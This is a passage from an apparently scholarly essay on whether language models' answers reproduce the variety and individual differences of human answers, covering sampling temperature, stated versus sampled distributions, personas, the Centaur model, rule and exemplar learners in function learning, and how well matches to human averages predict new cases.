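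Raising the temperature has less effect when the probabilities are more concentrated. If one of two answers has a probability of 0.999, doubling the temperature lowers it only to 0.97. On some targets, Jang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its top answer more than a million times the probability of the next. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allowed a maximum of 2.

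Brousse and Radpour saw the same thing in their study of "even" and "only". They had Llama 3.3 rate each sentence 20 times in each of four layouts of the rating scale, at temperature 1. It gave sentences with "only" the maximum rating of 5 all 2,400 times. When they varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on a subset of the sentences, the ratings remained highly stable. Since each answer was a single digit, the model must have put nearly all its probability on one rating.

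*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* shows what happens when raising a model's temperature does make its responses more varied. Rodriguez and colleagues measured how typical each word association was by how many standard deviations its popularity among people was above or below the average for all human responses to the same cue. For the cue "beach", 47% of people said "sand", so that response counts as highly typical.

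| Source of the associations | Distinct responses per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral, temperature 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral, temperature 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama, temperature 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, temperature 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, temperature 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At temperature 2, Mistral gave nearly as many different responses per cue as people did, and it used more distinct words across all 490 cues (9,749 against 9,175). But its responses were much less typical, and the added variety came largely from words that few or no people would say. Raising the temperature barely changed Qwen's responses. No setting gave any of the three models both the variety and the typicality of the human responses.

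Raising the temperature harms longer answers more, because the software applies it to each piece of text separately and one odd choice can derail what follows. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a preference-trained model to 1.4, its two-sentence stories about a doctor began to include strings that weren't words. They proposed changing the training instead, with separate settings for how varied the answers should be and how close they should stay to the original model. In theory, one value of the variety setting preserves the raters' split, apart from the original model's own leanings. But quality fell as variety increased, so the best results came from a setting between that value and ordinary preference training.

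### Stating a distribution instead of sampling from it

The gap *CogGym* found between Gemini's stated distributions and its sampled answers is common. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models come closer to the human distribution when they state it than when researchers sample their answers.

Jang and colleagues centred their study on this contrast. GPT-4o could describe their target distributions almost perfectly, with an average distance of 0.03, but its individual draws were at least 0.43 away whatever instructions they added. The accurate descriptions are less impressive than they look, because the prompt already contained the target and the model had to do little more than copy it.

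Their test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more informative, because GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 personas, short descriptions of people of different ages, races, incomes and so on, the distance between the pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. When it gave the whole distribution in one answer, the distance was 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the stated distributions were least accurate, their distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

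Stating a distribution may be easier because the narrowing does less harm there. A model that always gives its single best answer will say "A" every time someone asks it to choose between A and B, but if asked for percentages, its single best answer can be "70% A, 30% B". The model needs to be capable enough to produce sensible percentages. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters listed outcomes with their probabilities, and drawing from that list worked poorly.

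*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) tested the approach outside the United States, using World Values Survey data from 2,414 Turkish respondents. In one method, a model answered separately as each of 40 personas based on real respondents. In the other, the model stated the distribution of answers for the whole population. Across four invented scenarios, the most popular option received an average of 69% of the personas' choices, but only 36% in the stated distributions. This comparison shows how much the two methods differ, but not which is more accurate.

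All three models tested matched the real survey answers better when they stated the distribution, by about 7 to 10 points out of 100. But the spread of their answers went from too narrow to too wide, with standard deviations rising from between 0.40 and 0.56 times the human one to between 1.26 and 1.37 times. A model that states a distribution can therefore exaggerate disagreement, which would mislead anyone who wants to know whether a case divides people.

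Some of the accuracy may also come from memory. A distribution the model stated came within 0.05 of the result of a past national election, but that result was well known before the model's training ended. With personas, the model gave the largest party 88%, compared with its true share of 42.6%. In another test, Özkan found that changing a relevant detail in the prompt moved the model's average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, while changing an irrelevant detail moved it by 1.49. The model's response to the relevant change is therefore poor evidence that it could predict how real opinion would shift in a new situation.

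### Matching the spread on every question

A model's repeated answers can match the spread of human answers on every question and still include combinations that no person gives. Suppose half the people in a population say yes to two questions and the other half say no to both. A model that answers each question independently, with a 50% chance of yes, matches the population on each question, but half the time it says yes to one and no to the other, which nobody in the population does.

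| Answers to the two questions | People | Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 50% | 25% |
| No to both | 50% | 25% |
| One yes and one no | 0% | 50% |

Half of the sampler's pairs contain one yes and one no, but no person gives such a pair. The sampler's answers also vary too little once they are added up. With ten such questions, each person says yes either ten times or not at all, so the variance of the totals is 25. The sampler's totals cluster around five, with a variance of 2.5. A researcher who checked only one question at a time would find that the distributions match perfectly, and would miss that the sampler's total scores have a tenth of the human variance. The sampler's answers vary because of momentary noise rather than the lasting personal deviations described in the first section.

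If the model answers both questions in one conversation, it can avoid the problem, because its first answer becomes part of the text it uses to produce the second. Pretraining should encourage consistent answers, since a writer who says yes to the first question will usually say yes to the second. In separate conversations, nothing links the two answers unless the prompt does.

### Giving the model a persona

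Describing the same person in each prompt is meant to give the model a persona, so that its answers might stay consistent within each persona and differ between personas. When Jang and colleagues repeated a question 50 times to the same persona, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. That consistency would be normal in a person with settled opinions, but different personas also agreed with one another too often, which is why their pooled answers were so far from the survey's. Copying the personas' demographic details from the actual respondents didn't help.

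Özkan found that varying the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 left the spread at about half the human level. A higher temperature makes each persona's answers vary more, but the missing variation is between personas. Adding a backstory to each persona lowered the match to the survey by 10 to 11 points and cut the standard deviation to between 0.20 and 0.37 of the human one.

Models also match narrower groups less well than whole populations. Hu and colleagues report that naming a group lowered the scores of five leading models by an average of 1.3 to 4.6 points. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop on ordinary questions is probably smaller. Shah and colleagues describe research on personas as at an early stage, with conflicting results.

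Jang and colleagues improved on plain personas by varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls. This reduced the distance from the survey answers from 0.46 to 0.36. The gap between Democratic and Republican personas also followed the real gap more closely across questions (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68), so the added variation was more than noise. But the method makes up for missing differences between people partly by making each simulated person less consistent, since a persona's answer can change just because the options are reordered.

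### Training on individuals' choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on text versions of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices. During training, they counted only the model's errors in predicting participants' choices. The model could base each prediction on the same participant's earlier behavior, so training rewarded it for picking up on individual habits.

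The first test of Centaur used new participants from experiments that were in its training data. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

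In a harder test, Centaur had to produce whole sequences of choices based only on its own earlier choices. In a game of repeated choices between two options with uncertain rewards, its runs averaged 54.1 points (standard deviation 2.89), compared with 52.8 for people (standard deviation 2.90).

Binz and colleagues also used the two-step task, in which a player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet it flies to. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other. Suppose a ship makes an unusual trip and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will pick the same ship again. A player who thinks about the routes will switch to the other ship, because that ship usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. Some people play one way, some the other, and some mix the two. Centaur's runs showed the same range,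 with two peaks like the human distribution. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that the two distributions correspond.

This is the best evidence that many runs of one model can resemble many people. Each run can develop its own style and keep to it, which the sampler in the two-question example could not do. However, both games were among the experiments in Centaur's training data. Binz and colleagues also tested it on new material, including the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships, a game with three options instead of two, and logical reasoning problems. It predicted people's next choices better than the original Llama on all of these, but that doesn't show whether its own runs would vary as people do.

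Critics have questioned how far Centaur's predictions and simulations can be trusted. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) compared the model's predictions with the behaviour it generated on three tasks, including one where participants must adapt when the better option changes. Centaur predicted people's choices well, but the behaviour it generated differed systematically from theirs.

Other critics argue that Centaur can predict choices without understanding the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had fitted people best. The researchers deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. When the researchers deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it still outperformed them on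 two. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

The "J" test is hard to interpret because the people whose choices Centaur had to predict had never received that instruction. Still, the results suggest that much of Centaur's success comes from patterns in what a participant has already chosen. Those patterns are real individual differences that a good model should use, but they don't help it predict a person's first answer to an unfamiliar question.

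Critics also dispute whether Centaur resembles a human mind at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". A news report in Science (2025) described critics' complaints that it could remember far more digits than people can and respond at superhuman speed. A model can evidently match the spread of human choices in one game without having human limits in another.

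In *SimBench*, Hu and colleagues tested Centaur on questions about whole groups, where it had no individual's history to draw on. It scored 8.5 out of 100, which was better than the base version of Llama but below the 16.6 scored by the ordinary tuned version of Llama. Centaur was better at preserving disagreement on divided questions, while the ordinary tuned version did better where people agreed. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur ranked second among the models when the researchers sampled its answers repeatedly and last when they asked it to state how people would divide, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for general-purpose models.

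## People who learn the same examples and extend them differently

People who give the same answers to familiar questions can give very different answers to an unfamiliar one. Psychologists have shown this in function learning, where a person learns from examples how one quantity depends on another. Most people who have learned the examples can answer questions that fall between them (interpolation) well. When a question falls outside the range of the examples (extrapolation), they don't determine the answer, so it depends on the learner's inductive bias.

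### Learning a curve from its middle

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) had 108 students predict how strongly an unknown substance would arouse people. A horizontal bar showed the amount of the substance, from 0 to 100. The student set the length of a second bar, from 0 to 250, and a third bar then showed the correct level. The 200 training trials used only amounts from 30 to 70. The students then answered 45 new questions without feedback, 15 each below, inside and above that range.

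A third of the students learned a straight line, a third learned an exponential curve and a third learned this quadratic:

y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12

The curve is an arch that peaks at 210 when x is 50. Within the trained range it drops only to about 177, but it falls almost to zero when x is 0 or 100.

By the end of training, the students' predictions were off by 2.4 units on average, and by only 3.2 on new amounts inside the trained range. Outside that range, the average answers followed the general shape of each rule but were too low for the straight line and too high for the two curves. Students who had seen eight different amounts many times did not differ reliably from those who had seen 50 amounts a few times. In a second experiment, 24 students who were told only to learn each pair produced nearly the same average arch.

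DeLosh and colleagues also checked whether the averages described individuals. For the straight line and the exponential curve, every student extrapolated in the same direction as the average. Of the 36 students who learned the arch, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end, and two at neither end, where they kept giving answers they had learned in training. There were no borderline cases. DeLosh and colleagues point out that the training and interpolation answers alone would not have revealed these differences.

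Even two people can noticeably change an average. At the extremes, the 29 students who extrapolated at both ends averaged 63 on the low side and 81 on the high side. Including the two who extrapolated at neither end raises the averages to 72 and 89, so those two answered about 200 at each end. The 29 also differed among themselves. Some followed the arch closely as it fell towards zero, so others must have stayed well above 63.

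To explain the averages, DeLosh and colleagues proposed a learner that remembers examples and, when asked about an amount beyond them, extends a straight line through the nearest ones. For the arch, a line through the examples at 30 and 35 reaches about 89 at 0. In *A rational model of function learning*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) note that people's average answers in this task fall between these lines and the true curve.

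The averages rule out some explanations of how the group answered. If all the students had worked out the quadratic rule and applied it accurately, their average would have been close to zero at the ends. If they had all only repeated remembered answers, the average would have stayed near 177 or above. But, as with the averaged learning curves described earlier, the same averages could arise if some students' answers followed the arch and others' flattened out early.

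### Rule learners and exemplar learners

Does a person who extends a rule in one task also do so in others? McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, investigated this with a V-shaped function. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, later repeated the task. Participants imagined that they worked for NASA and were studying an organism from Mars that absorbs one element, Zebon, and releases another, Beros. They had to predict the second amount from the first:

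Beros = 229.2 − 2.197 × Zebon, when Zebon is below 100

Beros = −210 + 2.197 × Zebon, when Zebon is above 100

Participants trained on odd amounts of Zebon between 80 and 120, for which the correct answers run from about 12 to 51. The test included amounts from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150, for which the V-shaped function gives answers from about 64 to 120. Participants had seen no answers that high in training, so memorising the training answers was not enough to get these right.

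McDaniel and colleagues called participants rule learners if their answers kept rising outside the trained range, and exemplar learners if their answers stayed roughly flat. A participant counted as a rule learner only if the 95% confidence interval for their average error on amounts outside that range lay entirely below 34.72. Someone who always answered 51 would be off by about 41 on average, so they would not qualify. But the cut-off is generous, because someone whose answers rose at only a third of the correct rate would be off by about 27 and still count as having learned the V.

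Some participants extended the V in a third way, as a zigzag that changes direction every 20 units. A zigzag is a rule and fits all the training examples perfectly, but its answers stay within the trained range. If the researchers had measured only the distance from the V, they would have mistaken these people for exemplar learners, so they also measured the distance from the zigzag.

When Herzog and Goldwater repeated the experiment online, 24 of the 96 participants didn't learn the training examples well enough to be classified, and another had missing data. Of the other 71, 16 extended the V, 12 extended the zigzag and 43 were exemplar learners, so flat answers were the most common. In the arch experiment, only two of the 36 students gave flat answers at both ends. The two experiments used different people, functions and criteria, but the contrast suggests that the share of people who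 extend a rule depends heavily on the task.

The individual tendency carried over to other tasks. McDaniel and colleagues gave their participants categorisation tasks in the weeks after the function-learning task. Rule learners were less likely to sort new items by superficial resemblance to old ones. After training on an abstract category, they also did well on a new categorisation task, while exemplar learners did not. In the first section's terms, a difference that lasts for weeks is part of the personal deviation rather than momentary noise.

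Herzog and Goldwater compared the V-shaped task with four others. In one, participants learned to sort made-up words into plants, which ended in "t", and animals, which ended in "k". After learning that "lonsink" was an animal, they saw "lonsint". The last letter makes it a plant, but its resemblance to the earlier word suggests an animal. Rule learners on the V-shaped task also tended to be rule learners on the word task (a correlation of 0.32) and on a task with coloured shapes (0.40), and to match pictures by the roles of the objects in them (0.31). The correlation with a task about food allergies was 0.24, which was not statistically reliable.

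These correlations are modest, so knowing how someone extends one set of examples gives only a rough idea of how they will extend another. The share of participants who counted as rule learners also varied by task, from 25% for the words to 44% for the shapes. Some exemplar learners had looked for a rule but not found one. Herzog and Goldwater asked 44 participants about the shapes task, and 17 reported this.

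The two studies differ on whether working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, explains the difference. McDaniel and colleagues found that working memory was associated with relying on rules. Herzog and Goldwater found almost no relationship, but were not confident that there was none.

McDaniel and colleagues later found a similar pattern in university biology and chemistry classes, according to Herzog and Goldwater. Rule and exemplar learners did equally well on exam questions about material they had already seen, but rule learners did better on questions that required them to apply it to something new.

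### Knowing a rule without applying it

A person may have learned the rule even if their extrapolation is flat or inaccurate. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, tested this with 511 online participants, who learned how three bacteria cultures shrank over time, slowly at first and then faster. For each culture, participants saw the correct number of bacteria at eight time points and then predicted the number at the next five. They also chose which of six graphs best showed the decline. Two were straight lines, two were accelerating declines and two were bell-shaped curves.

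More than a third of the participants whose predictions would have classified them as exemplar learners chose the graph with both the right shape and the right slope. Some would have done so by luck. If everyone who didn't know the rule had picked one of the six graphs at random, a success rate of exactly one-third would mean that a fifth knew it. In a second experiment, Said and Fischer found that lucky guesses did not account for the gap between recognising the rule and applying it.

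A person could know that a culture's decline was speeding up and still guess far too high. The steepest culture fell from 1,131 to 1,036 bacteria between the last two training points. Extending that drop in a straight line gives 559 at the final test point, but the correct number was 34. Half the participants chose a graph before predicting, so they had already seen the right curve among the six, yet their predictions were not reliably better than the other participants'.

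Some of the 43 exemplar learners in Herzog and Goldwater's study may therefore have recognised the V without using it to answer. Choosing a graph is easier than producing numbers, so their choice of graph doesn't show that they could have extended the V accurately. Language models can show a similar gap. GPT-4o, for example, described a distribution almost perfectly but could not sample from it.

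### One average from different kinds of learner

A simpler V shows how these differences affect a group's average. Suppose everyone learns y = |x − 100|, the distance of x from 100, from examples with x between 80 and 120. The table shows how three kinds of learner would extend the function beyond that range, and the average for a group that is half V learners and half exemplar learners.

| Input | V learner | Exemplar learner | Zigzag learner | Half V, half exemplar |
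|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 120 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 130 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| 140 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 150 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 35 |

At an input of 140, the half-and-half group averages 30 because half its members answer 40 and the other half answer 20. The average curve continues the V at half the correct slope, as a single cautious learner might, but no one in the group does this. All the members gave the same answers for inputs from 80 to 120, so those answers could not be used to predict the split.

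Suppose a researcher fits a model to the group's answers between 80 and 120, then uses it to predict the answer at 140. The model could predict 40, 30, 20 or 0, and each prediction is consistent with a perfect fit to the data. As in the 20/80 group, a prediction of 30 would match the average but none of the members.

The average also depends on how many learners of each kind are in the group. With the proportions Herzog and Goldwater found (16 V learners, 12 zigzag learners and 43 exemplar learners), the average would be about 21 at both 130 and 140, and 25 at 150. The curve is nearly flat because the V and zigzag learners' answers largely cancel out. It would look like the curve of a group with only exemplar learners, although 28 of the 71 learners had found a rule. A model that answered 21 at 140 would be about one point from the 43 exemplar learners and about 20 points from everyone else.

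### How smooth a curve language models expect

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar task in text. The prompt contained up to 49 pairs of numbers, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. With enough examples, the errors of three Qwen3 models came close to those of a statistical method that was given in advance the kind of function that had produced the pairs.

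Akata and colleagues used Gaussian processes to estimate which kinds of function the models' answers fit best. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel is a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs are related, usually depending on how far apart the inputs are. Some kernels make smooth curves more probable, and others make jagged ones more probable. Given the examples so far, each kernel gives a bell-curve distribution for the next output. The researchers calculated how probable the model's actual answer was under each kernel and used the best-scoring kernel to approximate the model's inductive bias.

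Lucas and colleagues had already used Gaussian processes to model people, and showed that learning a rule and relying on similarity can be the same thing. Suppose a learner believes that y = bx, where the unknown slope b has a bell-curve prior centred on zero with a variance of 1. Before the learner sees any data, the outputs they expect at two inputs, x and x′, have a covariance of x × x′. A second learner who uses this covariance as the measure of similarity between inputs, without knowing the formula, will make the same predictions. The labels "rule learner" and "exemplar learner" therefore describe how people extend examples better than they describe the mental process behind the answers.

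The language models' answers were most probable under the most jagged kernel and least probable under the smoothest when the functions had one input, but the smoothest kernel scored best when they had three or four. Akata and colleagues contrast the one-input result with earlier evidence that people expect smooth, predictable functions, though they did not test people on the task they gave the models.

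The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the scoring method favours jagged kernels. If a kernel's bell curve has a standard deviation of σ and the model's answer is a distance d from its centre, the log of the answer's probability density is, apart from a constant,

−ln σ − d²/(2σ²)

Suppose an answer is 2 units from the centre of two bell curves, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. The answer scores −7.3 under the narrow curve and −1.2 under the wide one, which is much higher. Jagged kernels generally produce wider bell curves, so they penalize noisy answers less, whatever answer the model predicts.

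Akata and colleagues checked this by scoring predictions from a Gaussian process whose kernel favored smooth functions. Their method wrongly assigned these predictions a higher probability under the jagged kernel. After they corrected for this, the language models' answers became more probable under smoother kernels in some cases. The answers still seemed to favor functions whose values change over short distances, but there is only weak evidence that they favor rougher curves than people's answers do.

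The task also provides little evidence about extrapolation. The new inputs came from the same range as the examples, so the models were mostly interpolating between them. V learners, zigzag learners and exemplar learners would all give nearly the same answers to such questions.

Extra training on smooth functions made the Qwen models' answers more probable under the smooth kernel, so training can change this inductive bias. Two versions of one model could therefore learn the same examples equally well and extend them differently, as two people can. Models also share at least one known human tendency. Akata and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 favoured increasing functions, and most of the human chains also ended on increasing functions.

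### A network trained on problems that Claude wrote

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, used a language model more indirectly. They asked Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, to name about 10,000 pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and to write 20 numerical examples for each pair. They then trained a separate neural network to predict each output in these problems from the examples before it. They called the trained network ERMI, short for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference".

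About 75% of the problems followed a straight line, and most of the lines rose and passed close to zero. Training on them should bias a network toward such lines, and it did for ERMI, whose mean squared error was 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. Like people, ERMI also did better on straight lines than on curves that change direction, and better at interpolation than at extrapolation.

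Jagadish and colleagues then compared ERMI's extrapolations with people's in two ways. One comparison used an experiment in which 14 people learned the line y = 2.2x + 30, which DeLosh and colleagues had also used. Both the people and ERMI gave answers that were too low outside the trained range. A learner who expects lines to pass through zero would make this error at the low end, because the true line is at 30 when x is 0. The researchers took the human predictions from a published graph, so they compared ERMI with the group rather than with individuals.

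The other comparison used curves that 177 people had drawn by hand through 24 sets of points. The drawings came from *Function estimation*, a study of individual differences in how people draw functions. In one version, the points filled only the middle of the graph, so people had to continue the curve beyond them. ERMI's mean squared error in that version was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a similar network trained on functions from a prior that Lucas and colleagues had designed by hand to model people.

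These were individual drawings, but the measure still rewards a model for matching the average. When a model makes one prediction for everyone who sees the same points,

average squared error = (prediction − average human answer)² + variance of the human answers

The variance in people's answers is the same for every model, so the model closest to the average answer always has the lowest error. In the half-and-half group, a model that predicts 30 at 140 has an average squared error of 100, even though nobody gives that answer. A model that predicts 20 or 40, matching one kind of learner exactly, has an error of 200. ERMI's lower error shows that its curves were closer to the average drawing, but not that it continued the points as any one person did.

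Jagadish and colleagues compared models person by person in other tasks, estimating the share of people each model explained best. In one category-learning experiment, ERMI had the largest share at 43%, and a rival had 41%. In another, ERMI again had the largest share at 32%, compared with 24% for a model that relies on remembered examples and 20% for a rule-based model. ERMI's share was higher in two experiments on choosing between options, at 73% and 63%. The researchers did not report such shares for function learning, and they left models of individual differences to future work.

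ERMI's humanlike curves are good evidence that the expectations built into Claude's problems are enough to produce extrapolations close to the human average. They don't show that most people have those expectations, because different mixtures of learners can produce the same average curve. A researcher would need each person's answers outside the trained range to tell the mixtures apart.

The curves also don't show that Claude itself extrapolates as people do. Jagadish and colleagues tested language models directly as models of human behaviour too, and ERMI fitted the human data better than they did. So a language model can write problems that can be used to train another network to produce humanlike averages, even if its own answers are less humanlike.

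## What a match to averages predicts about one new case

The company that settles ownership disputes knows that its model's average answers came close to people's in earlier cases. To conclude that the model will give a humanlike answer to today's dispute, it needs an argument like this:

1. On the tested cases, the model's average answers match people's.
2. So the model shares the inductive bias that produced people's answers.
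3. That bias also determines the answers to the new case.
4. So the model will answer the new case as a person would.

Step 1 is a measurement, and the match is usually partial. Step 2 is a guess about why the answers match. It fails if different biases lead to the same answers on the tested cases, as they did for the people who learned a V-shaped function from its middle. Step 3 can fail even if step 2 is true, because the new case may depend on expectations that didn't affect answers on the tested cases. The conclusion is also unclear when people divide into groups that answer differently, because there is then no single answer that "a person" would give.

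Zhu and Griffiths reasoned in this way, cautiously, when they suggested that GPT-4's expectations about superhuman AI would probably resemble people's.

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a safety proposal from the AI research company Conjecture, relies on a related idea. According to the explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, the company wants AI systems that emulate human reasoning so that people can understand and control them. A successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

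Conjecture, however, wants to build in the resemblance rather than infer shared reasons from matching answers, which would make step 2 true by design. Its stated goal is only "predictably boundable systems", whose limits people can know in advance, not AI that already has the right values. Conjecture calls the proposal naive in the post's title and gives few technical details. On a later page, it recommends building AI from components, using language models sparingly and training them for specific, predictable tasks. A general-purpose model that happens to match human averages would not fit that description.

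### How far off a model can be and still look human

One way to support step 1 is to show that a model is as close to people as people are to one another, as Xiao and colleagues found for ownership. For a single question, call the average human answer μ, the variance of people's answers σ², and the model's answer m. The average squared distances are then

between the model and a random person: (m − μ)² + σ²

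between two random people: 2σ²

Measured by average squared difference, a model's answer is as close to people's answers as those answers are to one another when it is exactly one standard deviation from the human average. If people's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, a model that always answers 70 meets this condition, although 70 is higher than 84% of their answers.

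If the standard deviation is only 5, the model has to answer between 45 and 55 to do as well. The comparison therefore allows the largest errors on the questions where people disagree most. In the 20/80 group, any fixed answer from 20 to 80 would pass.

A model gains some of this tolerance by varying too little. If its answers vary from run to run with a variance of s², its average squared distance from a random person is

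(average model answer − μ)² + σ² + s²

A model whose answers vary as much as people's is as close to people as they are to one another only if it matches the human average exactly. If its variance is a tenth of the human variance, it can miss the average by 0.95 standard deviations and still be that close.

Averaging over many questions can hide a much larger error on one of them. Suppose people's answers to each of ten questions have a standard deviation of 10. A model that gives the exact human average on nine questions could be 31 points from the average on the tenth and still be closer to people, across all ten, than people are to one another. If today's dispute resembles the tenth question, the company would not learn of the problem from the overall score.

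### From a correlation to the size of a miss

A correlation between averages gives a better idea of the likely error, but only for questions like the tested ones. Suppose people's average answers to a set of questions have a standard deviation of 20 points. Someone who knew only the overall average, and guessed it every time, would typically miss by 20. For someone who uses the model's answers, the typical miss is

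20 × √(1 − R²)

The typical miss is about 13 points with an R² of 0.59, the best result on text in *CogGym*, and about 5 points with an R² of 0.93, the estimated ceiling for a second sample of people. If the misses follow a bell curve, about a third of them at an R² of 0.59 are larger than 13 points and one in twenty is larger than 25.

The figure of 13 assumes that the company first corrects the model's answers with the straight line that best fits them to the human averages. Without this correction the misses can be larger, because constant errors don't lower R².

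The model's error is typically even larger when predicting one person's answer. If individual answers to a question also have a standard deviation of 20 points, the model's typical distance from a random person's answer is √(13² + 20²), or about 24 points. A model that matched the human average exactly would still typically be off by 20 points. When people disagree this much, a closer match to the average only slightly improves predictions of what one person will say.

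All of these figures are averages over questions drawn from the same pool as the tested ones. For a different kind of question, R² doesn't limit the prediction error, which could be as large as the full range of the answer scale.

### Predicting the results of new experiments

The best evidence that a match can carry over to new cases comes from predicting the results of experiments. In a 2026 Nature study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with nearly 120,000 participants in total. The experiments measured 469 effects, each of which is how much a message or other treatment changed people's average answer. For each condition, the researchers had GPT-4 answer as if it were each of many people they described, then compared its average answers between conditions.

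An earlier version of the study, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. Memorization cannot explain this, because the correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended.

By the same formula, a correlation of 0.85 means that corrected predictions typically miss by about half the spread of the effects. GPT-4's predictions needed correcting because, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary, the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

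Newer models can predict the size of effects too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The table shows the models' errors, in standard deviations of the outcome, for 862 effects from 21 papers.

| Forecast | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
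| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 |

The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges did so about that often. Effects with wider ranges were harder to predict, so the width of a range gave some indication of how far to trust the forecast. A company would want the same kind of warning about a forecast for a new dispute.

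This is good evidence that what a model has learned from old experiments helps with new ones. But an unpublished experiment can still resemble earlier ones. Most of the 70 used text to change Americans' survey answers, which is a common design. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another study in which GPT-4 chose the correct outcomes of field experiments about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and on those outside the West.

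Success also depends on the model. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to forecast the results of a large study on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, close to the 0.87 of 119 human experts, while GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated at 0.07.

Vivalt's models were predicting other people's behaviour, not behaving like them. A model might correctly predict how people would divide a disputed object and still divide it differently itself, just as the distribution a model states can differ from the one its sampled answers form.

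### Similar mistakes

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared bias than shared correct answers, because many different methods lead to the correct answer. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday problems with two possible completions. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models both did well when the soup was on the stove, but often answered incorrectly when it was on the table.

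People were right 71% of the time, and Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model that fit them best, was right 61% of the time. Largely the same kinds of problem were hard for both (a correlation of 0.89). People tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, so carelessness doesn't fully explain those mistakes.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. Some neurons responded mainly to the specific content of a problem and others to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content neurons changed how closely the models matched people more than disturbing the structure neurons did. The researchers conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching, although they could test this directly only in the models.

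If they are right, step 2 of the company's argument is more plausible, but step 3 is harder to use. A reasoner that responds to the details of each case may handle two cases with the same structure quite differently. The model's answer to a new dispute would then resemble people's only if the same details influenced both. Within each kind of problem, the model's answers matched people's only moderately from one item to the next.

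More capable models can also match people less well. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time, much more often than people, but their answers matched people's less closely. A company that replaces its model with a more accurate one cannot assume that the new model will match people as well as the old one did.

Similar behaviour also doesn't require similar internal workings. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared copies of a small model, Pythia-14M, trained on the same text in the same order but from different random starting values. The copies learned to handle ambiguous words in much the same way over the course of training. But the components that mattered most for this, called attention heads, were in different layers in different copies. Since even copies this similar can produce the same behaviour differently, a match between a model's behaviour and a person's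 is weak evidence that they produce it in the same way.

### Equal scores, different rules

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed that models with equally good test scores can treat new cases differently. They trained small networks on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which all have equal numbers of a's and b's and no a after a b. They then gave the networks beginnings that no such string could have, such as ones where an a follows a b, and checked whether the networks still completed them with equal numbers of a's and b's.

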